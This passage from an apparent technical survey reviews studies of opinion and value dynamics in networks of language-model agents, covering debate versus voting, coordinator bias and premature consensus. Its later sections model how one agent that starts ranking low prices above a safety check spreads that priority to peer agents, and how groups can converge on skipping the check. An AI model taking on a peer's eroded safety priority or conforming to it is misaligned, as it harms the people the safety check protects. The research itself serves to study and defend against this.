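Here α measures the influence of the neighbour, and β measures the influence of the hidden belief h. When β = 0, the update is DeGroot's rule, and when h is the starting opinion, it is Friedkin and Johnsen's. Three agents in a ring discussed which disease a set of symptoms pointed to, over five rounds and ten cases. In many of the 90 runs, the probability of the correct disease rose above every agent's starting value, which neither classical rule allows.

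Pokharel and Dantu then fitted the rule to some runs of each case and used it to predict another. For Llama-3.1-70B, the hidden belief explained 44 per cent of the variation in the agents' changes of opinion, and averaging explained 5 per cent. For Qwen3-32B, the two did about equally poorly, at 8 and 10 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b, the hidden belief made predictions worse than useless, and averaging explained 13 per cent. They call gpt-oss-20b's behaviour essentially linear consensus, but averaging is a weak description of it because it leaves 87 per cent of the variation unexplained.

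### How a small bias adds up

If each round shifts the group's mean credence by b, the mean moves by tb over t rounds, stopping if it reaches 0 or 1. Suppose the glove supplier has closed and the agents start with a mean credence of 0.3 that it is open. A bias of 0.02 per round takes them to 0.36 after three rounds, 0.5 after ten, and certainty that it is open after 35. Starting them at 0.1 only delays that certainty by ten rounds.

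Even one round of this bias is large by the standards of the earlier theorems. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.02. One round of discussion would add a bias of that size, and ten rounds would add ten times as much.

A constant bias is a simplification, because an agent with a credence of 0.95 has little room to rise. But in Dhayalkar's simulations, populations of the two smallest Qwen models ended at the same credence whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. The effects of wording also accumulated. With the same network and starting opinions, simulated populations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with an average credence of 0.30 if agents sounded certain and 0.61 if they sounded unsure.

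Agents that stay anchored to their first opinion accumulate less bias. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *ValueFlow*) derives the limit under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. If a is the agents' openness to others and each round adds a bias of b, the total after t rounds is b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a), which never exceeds b/(1 − a). With b = 0.02 and a = 0.8, the total stays below 0.1 however long the agents talk. Without anchoring, it would reach 0.7 after 35 rounds.

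Larger models can be biased too, even when they don't determine how opinions change. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. The model put the number into words, a model then converted the words back into a number, and a formula updated the listeners' beliefs. Twenty agents, each hearing all the others, discussed a policy for 20 rounds. The policy was invented so that the models would have no strong prior views on it.

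When the formula made the agents easy to persuade, averaging predicted that they would agree near their starting mean of 0.50. GPT-5.4 agents agreed at 0.50 and GPT-5.4-mini agents at 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents agreed at 0.15 and Llama-4-Scout agents at 0.01. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average shift was less than 0.02 per round. The correlation between what speakers believed and what listeners understood was between 0.94 and 0.97 for all four models, but a high correlation doesn't rule out errors that always point the same way. When Akbar and colleagues made some of the agents stubborn, final opinions were close to those predicted by Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, which explained 93 to 99 per cent of their variation.

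### What an agent can see and what influences it

The classical models assume that an agent takes account of everyone it hears. Liu and colleagues distinguish exposure, meaning the messages available to an agent, from realised influence, meaning the weight each source actually has in its next opinion. Each source gets a score, which is the agent's exposure to it multiplied by a measure of how prominent the source is in the network. The source's realised weight is then

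Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ sᵢₖ^(1/β)

where sᵢⱼ is source j's score for agent i, and β is the attention width. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a width of 1, they get 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the weight. With a width of 0.25, they get 87, 11 and 2 per cent, and with a width of 10, about a third each.

Narrow attention can cap the effective number of signals. Suppose that one agent, the hub, is the top source for everyone else, and that the hub listens mostly to one other agent. Let ρ be the largest share of weight that any agent gives to sources other than its top one. Every agent gives at least 1 − ρ of its weight to this pair, so the pair holds at least 1 − ρ of all influence. The sum of squared influences is smallest when the two split that influence equally, so it is at least (1 − ρ)²/2. The effective number of signals is therefore at most 2/(1 − ρ)², or 8 if ρ is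 one half, however large the group is.

But the width needed to keep ρ below one half depends on how many sources each agent can see. If the top source scores three times as high as the next, a width of 0.38 is narrow enough when agents see ten sources, but it has to shrink to 0.14 when they see a thousand. So a large group in which everyone sees everyone can escape the cap unless attention narrows as the group grows.

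Very wide attention gives every visible source equal weight, so a star of 100 agents would still have only about 8.5 effective signals.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attention width is a setting in the software that runs the agents, not a measure of how the models themselves read. The software ranks each agent's sources by weight and keeps only as many of the top ones as it needs to cover 90 per cent of the total. In one task, a field team must choose a shelter after a chemical spill. The shared facts favour a lodge, but one agent knows that the road there has washed out, and another knows that a ranger station has a working radio. With a narrow width, an agent with no special information saw only the message from the hub, which always backed the wrong shelter, and chose the lodge. With a wide width, it also read the other messages and chose the station. In groups of 24 agents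 based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on such tasks was 0.09 with a narrow width and 0.73 with a wide one.

The theorem therefore describes what happens when a developer, or a search tool that selects notes, decides what reaches an agent's context. Whether a model that receives every message also concentrates on the most prominent senders is a separate question. Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that lowers a source's weight whenever it receives more than its share of attention. If the weights each source receives then add up to 1, all agents have equal influence.

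### Why the studies disagree about networks

In Dhayalkar's simulations, the network explained almost nothing about where the populations ended up, as DeGroot's theory predicts. In that theory, connectivity determines how fast agents agree, and if 10,000 agents start with random opinions and nobody dominates, every connected network should settle near the same average. Dhayalkar concludes that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. However, the starting conditions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in the final mean, which does contradict the theory. Yazici and colleagues likewise found that starting opinions predicted little about where agents agreed, while the network predicted how fast they did.

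The simulations also depend on a function fitted to the measured exchanges, since running 10,000 real agents would cost too much. Dhayalkar checked the function against groups of 12 real agents, and for all eight models it predicted each step better than averaging did. In those groups, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. However, the population tests used only two false claims, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Qwen2.5-7B's and Gemma-3-4B's credence in false claims in general drifted slightly downwards, yet their populations mostly came to believe these two.

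Networks matter more when they keep opposing groups apart. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied how strongly agents linked to others with the same initial view. With agents based on Llama 3.2 3B, opinions moved quickly towards agreement with the claim when most links crossed between the camps, but several opinions coexisted to the end when no links did. This fits the classical condition for consensus, that opinions must be able to travel between any two agents.

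Agents based on Gemma 3 4B barely changed their opinions in any of these networks until Cau and colleagues told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. The same model had changed its credences readily in Dhayalkar's experiment. The update rule therefore depends on how agents communicate as well as on the model. Cau and colleagues used only one network for each degree of separation, so some of the differences they found between networks may be due to chance.

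The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the false claims that the 7-billion-parameter version accepted, so model size alone doesn't determine how agents update. Among the larger models in Akbar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 agents agreed on values close to the starting mean, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents agreed on values far from it. Every agent in that study heard every other, so it doesn't test the effect of network structure.

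The subject probably matters more. On checkable claims, most of Dhayalkar's models shifted upwards on true statements and downwards on false ones, so departing from the averaging rule often helped. On contested topics, the models' own leanings replaced the group's starting opinions. The averaging rule fits better when agents have private evidence about something the model can't already know. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents received noisy estimates of an unknown number and kept giving some weight to their own. The influence-weighted average explained 74 per cent of the variation in the group's answers. The purchasing agents' estimates of the glove stock are closer to this case than to a debate about bitcoin.

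### Which results survive

Connected language-model agents tend to agree, as the theorems predict, but not always. In Dhayalkar's groups of 12, the gap between the highest and lowest opinions widened in 6 to 26 per cent of rounds, depending on the model, and some frontier models keep an assigned stance throughout a discussion. When agents do converge, the second eigenvalue predicts the speed well, though the best evidence comes from one model whose instructions included numerical weights.

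Golub and Jackson's wise-crowds theorem still holds for random error. If the group's consensus has a shared bias B, its expected squared error is B² + v/N, where v is the variance of one signal and N is the effective number of signals. Better networks and more agents reduce only the second term. The table gives the typical error for 100 agents whose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. The bias of 0.35 is how far Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents moved in Akbar and colleagues' study.

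| Shared bias | Typical error in a ring | Typical error in a star |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.121 |
| 0.35 | 0.351 | 0.357 |

Without bias, the star's error is more than three times the ring's. With a bias of 0.35, the two errors differ by less than 2 per cent, so an experiment on strongly biased agents would show little effect of the network. These figures assume that every agent has the same bias.

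Dhayalkar's simulations gave little support to the prediction that agents with fixed opinions eventually win everyone over. Up to 10 per cent of agents held a credence of 0.95 whatever they heard. If the others had started at 0.5 and moved halfway towards a random neighbour in each round, they would have reached about 0.85 after 30 rounds. In fact, the fixed agents moved the final average by at most 0.15, and mostly made agreement less common.

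Influence calculations remain useful if a developer bases them on the messages that reach each agent's context and adds an estimate of the model's bias. Dhayalkar suggests testing a model in pairs on claims known to be false before using it in a group. Testing one claim in one wording on his grid takes 49 exchanges. Since wording can change the result, the test should use the message format the team will use.

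## How the layout of a team of language models changes its errors

Changing a team's layout, meaning who talks to whom, will not remove a bias that all its agents share. The layout does affect the team's other errors, and it can create errors that the agents would not have made alone. Researchers have compared layouts mostly on questions with known answers, and mostly with models well behind today's best.

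### What each agent reads, and when

The table describes the common layouts for a team of five agents. The last column gives the total number of messages the agents read from one another.

| Layout | What each agent reads | Who decides | Messages read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents with a vote | Only the question | The majority | 0 |
| Chain | The message of the agent before it | The last agent | 4 |
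| Star with a coordinator | Members read the question, then the coordinator reads their answers | The coordinator | 4 per pass |
| Sparse exchange (two neighbours) | After answering alone, each agent reads its neighbours' last answers in every round | The majority | 10 per round |
| Complete exchange | After answering alone, each agent reads everyone's last answers in every round | The majority | 20 per round |

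Researchers call both exchange layouts "debate." Yunxuan Li and co-authors proposed the sparse version in 2024 to make debate more efficient. The comparisons below cover every layout except the chain.

### Premature consensus as something to count

Premature consensus occurs when some agents start with the correct answer but the group abandons it before anyone has examined it. To detect this, a researcher needs the agents' initial answers, the messages they exchanged and the final answer. At least one initial answer must be correct, the final answer must be wrong, and no message can have tested the correct answer against the evidence.

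The spider question described earlier meets this definition. Four of the seven agents began with the correct answer and were slightly more confident than the other three, so an initial vote would have given the correct answer. The three mistaken agents suggested that spiders might run towards people while looking for cover. All seven eventually accepted this, with confidence between 0.71 and 0.80. One cited the network's agreement as its reason. This fits repeated counting, because no agent had added any evidence.

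*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten copies of one small model on hard mathematics and science questions. The gap between how often at least one agent produced the right answer and how often the team's vote chose it reached 32.3 percentage points. This gap overstates the harm of talking, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94 per cent of the time.

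Comparing a team with independent answers from the same model gives a fairer measure. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B discuss 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The copies finished in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. Discussion turned disagreement into unanimous error on about one question in seven, though in some of these cases no copy may have started with the right answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also grew, from 0.08 to 0.27.

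### Debate against a vote

A layout in which agents communicate should at least be more accurate than a vote on the answers they gave before communicating. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using teams of five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

| Layout | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
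|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Complete exchange, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Complete exchange, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse exchange, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse exchange, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Coordinator, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Coordinator, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

The vote was the most accurate method on average with both models, although it used the least computation of the team methods. The largest losses were in arithmetic with Qwen, where one agent was right 81 per cent of the time and the vote 99 per cent, but a team with complete exchange was right only 76 per cent of the time after two rounds and 67 per cent after five.

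Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds its neighbours' latest answers to it. This is the same Pólya's urn process that described copied notes in a shared store. The expected share of correct answers stays the same from round to round, but the agents' answers grow more alike and agree early because the agents count the same answers repeatedly. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote on their independent answers is right 68 per cent of the time. Once talking has made all five give the same answer, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

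Real exchanges can improve the average answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out when they do. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round, f the chance that the round corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. The share then changes by

(1 − p)f − pb

which is negative when p exceeds f/(f + b). With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A team that starts at 60 per cent rises to 66, while one that starts at 90 falls to 84. The same exchange can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Even the improved team may do worse than a vote, because 66 per cent is still below the 68 that five independent agents would have reached.

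Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found more corrections than new mistakes in the exchanges they examined. They tested 23 mostly small open models, comparing three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine independent answers. Debate matched the vote on mathematics and academic questions but scored 2.3 points lower on common sense, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate had initially looked worse because long transcripts silently overflowed the models' context windows, and fixing this closed an average gap of 1.8 points.

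Teams that mixed models overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of one model. This suggests that copies of one model share errors they can't correct in one another. But the mixed teams did about one point worse on average than votes among those same models.

Other results favour debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), two GPT-4o agents inferred unstated product attributes over five rounds of debate and were right 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for a vote on ten answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate, whose many wins were largely offset by losses on other cases.

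Some of the earlier enthusiasm for teams came from comparing them with a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline of several independent answers. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over that baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams help in general.

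### What a coordinator adds

The coordinator layouts did worst in Choi and colleagues' comparison. On arithmetic with Qwen, the team was right 43 per cent of the time after two rounds, about half as often as one agent working alone. This is consistent with hub influence, since one agent's poor synthesis can replace several good answers. On medical and common-sense questions with Qwen, however, the same layout beat the vote by two or three points.

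A coordinator also passes on its own model's bias. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes teams in which some members ran on the same model as the coordinator and others ran on a different one. A GPT-3.5 coordinator's decisions matched 81 per cent of the GPT-3.5 members' answers and 69 per cent of the GPT-4o members' answers, although the GPT-4o members were right more often. The coordinator's decisions were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when the two models swapped roles.

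*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that web-research teams did better with strong members and a weak coordinator than the other way round. The members of those teams had to find the evidence, whereas members of the fact-checking teams only gave opinions on a claim the coordinator could judge itself. A developer with one strong model should therefore give it the role that requires the hardest reasoning.

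### More links and more self-reliance

The fact-checking teams in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* judged 448 claims from early 2025. In each round, a program combined an agent's answer with those it received, weighting each by its author's stated confidence. A self-weight between 0 and 1 set how much the agent's own answer counted, and 0.75 usually worked best. At that setting, each neighbour's answer has a weight of 0.25, so if all agents are equally confident, an agent's own answer gets only a third of the total weight in a complete team of seven and 60 per cent in a ring. The table shows accuracy at this setting.

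| Layout | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Rounds to agreement (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no team | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | – |
| Three-level hierarchy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | one pass |
| Star | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | one pass |
| Ring, two neighbours | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| Four neighbours | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 4.1 |
| Complete, six neighbours | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 3.4 |

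Teams with more links agreed sooner and were at least as accurate on average, so the results don't show that early agreement harms accuracy overall. The paper's warning about dense teams concerns their remaining errors. GPT-4o teams made more high-confidence errors when they had more links and a lower self-weight.

When the star's self-weight is 0, the program ignores the coordinator's answer and takes a vote among the six members. With GPT-4o, this vote was right 69 per cent of the time, about as often as a single answer. The members' accuracy was 65 per cent, and a vote among six independent agents with that accuracy would have reached 76 per cent. The copies of GPT-4o must have made many of the same mistakes, which indicates a shared bias.

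Most teams whose agents communicate beat this vote, unlike in Choi and colleagues' study, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the star layout, the members answer before the coordinator, so the weight the coordinator gives its own view can't affect them. Yet the GPT-4o members' accuracy ranged from 65 to 77 per cent as that weight changed, so something else must have varied too.

The self-weight is also an imperfect measure of independence. At a setting of 1, which the paper calls fully independent, agents still read their neighbours' reports before answering, and teams at this setting agreed fastest in every exchange layout. In the spider example, applying the program's formula to the first answers would not have changed any correct agent's answer at any self-weight. The agents gave up the right answer because of what they read, so limiting a neighbour's numerical weight may do little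 if the agent still reads that neighbour's argument.

How readily agents yield to their peers also depends on the model. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) placed agents in networks with mostly local links and some long-range ones. One agent at a time learned what share of its peers disagreed with it on a yes-or-no question, such as whether it valued promoting green energy, and then answered again. The agents' responses followed an S-shaped curve. They held steady under low pressure and switched abruptly at a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, but GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority did. Switching from yes to no took a different amount of pressure than switching from no to yes.

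Such thresholds can matter more than the number of links. Suppose ten agents in a complete network start six to four in favour of the right answer and reconsider one at a time in random order. If they switch only when more than 70 per cent of the others disagree, nobody switches, and a vote gives the right answer. If they switch when more than 40 per cent disagree, the group always becomes unanimous, and in 30 per cent of cases it agrees on the wrong answer. The result then depends on who happens to reconsider first, so early agreement decides it. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked about opinions, so their study measures conformity but not error.

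### When the agents hold different evidence

Voting combines agents' answers but not the reasons behind them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five see the same four criteria, which favour the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favour the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. Every agent therefore has four reasons for the wrong choice and two for the right one, although the ten criteria together favour the right one six to four.

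One agent with the full file chose the correct candidate 92.5 per cent of the time. A vote among five agents with partial files was right only 7.7 per cent of the time. With 30 answers, the vote was right 1 per cent of the time, because adding votes made the answer favoured by the misleading shared evidence more certain to win. Debate was right 18.2 per cent of the time, better than voting but below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6 per cent of cases, and the shared criteria, which all five brought up, dominated the discussion. When an agent's four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that candidate only 4.4 per cent of the time.

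Exchanging messages unrelated to the question gave 24.8 per cent, so the gain over voting doesn't prove that the agents learned from one another. Full-file accuracy also suggests that developers should put the evidence into one agent's context when it fits.

Dividing work among agents can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Kim and colleagues compared one agent with four team layouts on six kinds of task, matching the total number of reasoning tokens. On financial analysis, success rose from 35 per cent for one agent to 63 per cent for a star and 61 per cent for complete exchange. Members could research regulation, company filings and operations separately and bring back different evidence. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, one agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, the star 28 per cent and complete exchange 33 per cent. The social learning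 mechanisms don't explain these losses, which occurred because the teams used their limited tokens to divide work that didn't need dividing.

Kim and colleagues also report that "independent" agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a star. A program joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote. The figure comes from analysing execution records, and the difference in failure rates was much smaller. Independent agents failed on 63 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 54 per cent for the star and 53 per cent for a single agent.

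Adding agents seems to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold fitted 15 of 16 further combinations of models and tasks, but the statistical term behind it weakened under stricter tests. It resembles the threshold for debate, although here the harm comes mainly from coordination overhead.

### Choosing who talks to whom, and when

Collecting independent answers before discussion is the best-supported choice. It adds no work when the agents are going to answer anyway, and keeping the answers on record lets a developer see whether discussion changed a correct majority answer. It works badly alone when each agent has only part of the evidence, so in that case the agents should first list what they know without giving an answer.

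The results favour keeping later exchange short. Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy in ten mixed teams rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent with the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) likewise reports that more discussion before a vote lowered accuracy. Eo and co-authors (2025) started a discussion only when confidence in the first answer was low. This saves tokens, but the agents would never discuss a mistake that they all made confidently. These comparisons did not test intermittent exchange, which helped people preserve transient diversity.

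Removing links between agents reduces how much they have to read but does little for accuracy. Sparse and complete exchange scored within about a point of each other in Choi and colleagues' averages, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others. Sparse links can also keep agents from combining scattered evidence, since a fact needs three rounds to reach everyone in a ring of seven agents. Sparse links matter more when agents choose which experiments to run, as the scientists in Zollman's model did.

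Giving agents more reason to keep their own answers helps when those answers are mostly right. When Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, accuracy after two rounds rose by about three points to 76 per cent, slightly below the accuracy of a plain vote. Letting agents keep every correct answer raised it to about 82 per cent, but this requires knowing which answers are correct, which isn't possible in a real system. When most agents start with the same misleading evidence, giving them more reason to keep their answers would only preserve the error.

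A developer can often replace a coordinator's judgment with a vote if the question has a fixed set of answers. Coordinators are more useful for dividing up research, but Kim and colleagues' star teams used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent for a given level of performance. Rotating the coordinator role after each round can increase the first coordinator's influence. If five agents in a star averaged opinions by DeGroot's rule, a permanent coordinator would have 38 per cent of the influence. If the role rotated each round, the first coordinator would have 49 per cent, because its opinion would affect everyone's before the next one took over. If the role rotates between questions instead, each answer still depends heavily on one agent, but the same agent's bias doesn't affect every answer.

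## How far one agent's changed values travel through a group

The comparisons of layouts mostly counted wrong answers to questions that had right ones. If one of the ten purchasing agents begins to rank low prices above the safety check, that change can't be checked against an answer key. The important measure is then how far the other nine shift their own priorities after reading its messages. *ValueFlow* (Liu et al.) measures such shifts, first in a single agent and then across a network.

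### Measuring a value and its movement

The 56 values come from a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and range from equality and honesty to wealth and obedience. Each value has ten questions. Answering "yes" endorses the value on seven of them and rejects it on the other three. The judging model rates how strongly each answer leans towards "yes", and the researchers reverse the ratings for the three negative questions before averaging all ten. On a sample of 224 answers, the judge's ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.8 points.

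To measure how an agent responds to others, they showed it five other agents' answers before it gave its own. Some of the five had instructions to embrace or reject the value, and the researchers varied how strongly the group leaned. They then fitted a straight line:

y = βx̄ + c

Here x̄ is the average score of the five peers and y is the agent's own score. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with β = 0 ignores its peers, and one with β = 1 moves as far as their average does. If one of the five peers moves from 0 to 10, their average rises by two points and the agent's score changes by 2β points.

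| Model | Average susceptibility over 56 values | Shift when one of five peers moves from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.8 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.61 | 1.2 points |

Susceptibility differed widely between values. For Qwen3-8B, it was about 1 for preserving one's public image and for detachment from worldly concerns, and 0.89 for curiosity. Values concerned with others' welfare, such as honesty, loyalty and equality, averaged 0.45, while each of the survey's three other broad groups averaged a little over 0.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that pressure changes widely shared social values less easily. However, pleasure and enjoying life averaged only 0.42, which fits that explanation less well. Politeness, obedience, self-discipline and honouring one's elders, perhaps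 the closest matches to following a safety rule, averaged 0.48. The ranking of values was only moderately consistent when the researchers used new questions (a rank correlation of 0.60), so the figure for any single value is uncertain.

Some of the change in the agent's score comes from deference to a confident tone. The score varied over a range of 1.9 points when the peers sounded very sure of themselves but expressed no particular value, compared with 6.1 points when they pushed a value.

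Agents also shifted more when the five peers had different backgrounds, such as different countries and professions, than when all five shared one, although the peers' average score was about the same in both cases. An agent may treat varied wording as a sign of independent sources. If so, copies of one model with different personas could repeat the same changed priority and seem to confirm it independently.

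### What survives ten layers

Suppose agents work in layers of five, and each agent reads all five answers from the layer before. If the first layer's scores deviate from their usual level by D, the next layer's deviate by βD and the one after that by β²D, where β is the value's susceptibility. Liu and colleagues tested three values with susceptibilities of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. After ten further layers, 82 per cent of the deviation should remain for the first value, 0.5 per cent for the second, and about three millionths for the third. If only one agent in the first layer changes, the later deviations are a fifth as large.

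The deviation fades because every layer's calculation includes the constant c, which represents what the agents would say anyway. DeGroot's averaging agents have no such constant, so in this arrangement they would pass on the whole deviation indefinitely.

The researchers changed all five agents in the first layer and tracked the scores. The values recovered in the order the arithmetic predicts. The most susceptible value stayed far from its usual level and recovered slowly, while the least susceptible one returned towards its usual level within the first few rounds. Across six values tested in several layouts, the more susceptible ones also tended to spread further, but six values are too few for a reliable estimate.

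A more realistic test gave a less reassuring result. One agent planned an opinion piece, another drafted it from the plan, and a third revised the draft. Only the planner was told to hold a particular value, and another model scored each text from 1 to 7 for how far it endorsed that value. The table compares the final text with the prediction from the susceptibilities after two steps.

| Value given to the planner | Susceptibility | Final score without the instruction | Planner's score with it | Predicted final score | Measured final score |
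|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | 0.99 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| National security | 0.81 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The deviation on national security was expected to shrink by about a third, but it did not shrink. One reason may be that the drafter had to follow the plan, whereas the agents answering survey questions only had to consider their peers' views. The scale also stops at 7, so it could hide some fading. For a hospital team in which one agent writes the purchasing policy and others turn it into orders, the writing task is probably a better guide than the survey.

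### When the changed agent keeps talking

The layers describe a disturbance that happens once. If agents keep reading one another, an agent that stays changed renews the deviation in every round. Suppose that one of ten agents in a complete network stays at D, and that each of the others responds with slope β to the average of the nine agents it reads. Their own deviation z then settles where

z = β(D + 8z)/9

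which gives z = βD/(9 − 8β). With a slope of 1, all nine end up at D, just as averaging agents end up agreeing with a cheater.

A shared store has a similar effect, because a note stays after its author has gone. Suppose a store holds ten notes, one of which deviates by D. Each later agent reads every note and adds a note that deviates by β times the store's average deviation.

| Susceptibility | Deviation left after ten layers | Deviation of the other nine agents when one stays changed, as a share of D | Store's average deviation left after ten more notes |
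|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.59 | 0.5% | 14% | 76% |
| 0.28 | 0.0003% | 4% | 61% |

In a layered team, each agent reads only weakened copies of the original change. Agents that read from a store also see the original, so the deviation hardly fades. The store's average starts at only a tenth of D, so each reader moves only a little, although many are affected. These figures assume that an agent responds to nine peers or twenty notes as it does to five answers, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

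### Where the changed agent sits

To compare layouts, Liu and colleagues define system susceptibility as the average change in the final agents' scores divided by the change the researchers tried to make in one agent's score. If they try to push one agent from 7 to 0 and the only final agent moves from 7 to 6, system susceptibility is 1/7, or 0.14. They tested six layouts of Qwen3-8B agents, and average susceptibility ranged from 0.11 for a tree to 0.21 for a mesh. The layouts also differed in size, from four to eleven agents, so these averages don't show which shape is safest.

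Comparisons within one layout are more informative. A changed agent had more effect if it was central or if its messages could reach more of the final agents. It had less effect if it read many unchanged agents. The researchers changed an agent by adding slanted answers to its input, where answers from other agents diluted them.

A single agent can also be affected much more than the average. In a further test of 60 combinations of value, layout and position, the most affected final agent typically moved 2.4 times as far as the average. In 15 combinations it moved by more than 30 per cent of the intended change. A simple formula based on susceptibility, reach and number of inputs explained 12 per cent of the variation in system susceptibility, so the arithmetic for layers is only a rough guide to other layouts.

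Liu and colleagues recommend putting less susceptible models near the end of a chain. If a Llama agent and a Gemma agent both follow the agent whose values changed, about 20 per cent of the deviation survives in either order, because Llama passes on about 32 per cent of what it receives and Gemma about 61 per cent. But if the change starts in the middle agent, only the last agent can weaken it, so about 32 per cent survives if that agent is Llama and 61 per cent if it is Gemma.

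### Conventions that no agent preferred

In these experiments, the researchers chose which agent to change and in which direction. A group can also develop a preference that none of its members showed beforehand. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five turns, and the prompt did not mention a larger group.

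Each group settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds, and larger groups of up to 200 agents were about as fast. The letters had no meaning, so each should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others.

Part of this came from individual preferences. When the list contained the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly chose A from the start. To rule out such preferences, Ashery and colleagues ran games with only Q and M. Agents of all four models showed no statistically detectable preference on their first turn, but the groups still favoured one letter.

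The table of choices for Llama-3.1-70B shows how this happened. On the first turn, agents chose M 51 per cent of the time. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so choices on the second turn were also balanced. By the third turn, some agents had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q chose M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across all agents, M made up 56 per cent of third-turn choices, and each further match on M made later matches on M more likely.

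The agents were therefore biased from the start in how they responded to a history of failures, which a test without any history could not reveal. In the hospital, each purchasing agent might pass an individual test of its priorities, while the team settles on an order form that leaves out the safety check because matching forms get processed faster.

### Contagion thresholds

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention. They added agents that always used the other letter and looked for the smallest share that converted everyone else. That share ranged from 2 per cent, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama-3.1-70B groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without such agents. Earlier experiments with people supported a threshold of about 25 per cent.

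Susceptibility below 1 means that a small deviation fades in proportion to its size. A threshold means that the same kind of deviation can fade or take over, depending on how many agents share it. Suppose that every agent in a large network has four contacts and starts skipping the safety check once two of them do. Let ρ be the share who skip it from the start and q the chance that a given contact ends up skipping it. Apart from the agent in question, that contact has three others, and at least two of them skip the check with probability 3q² − 2q³. This gives

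q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³)

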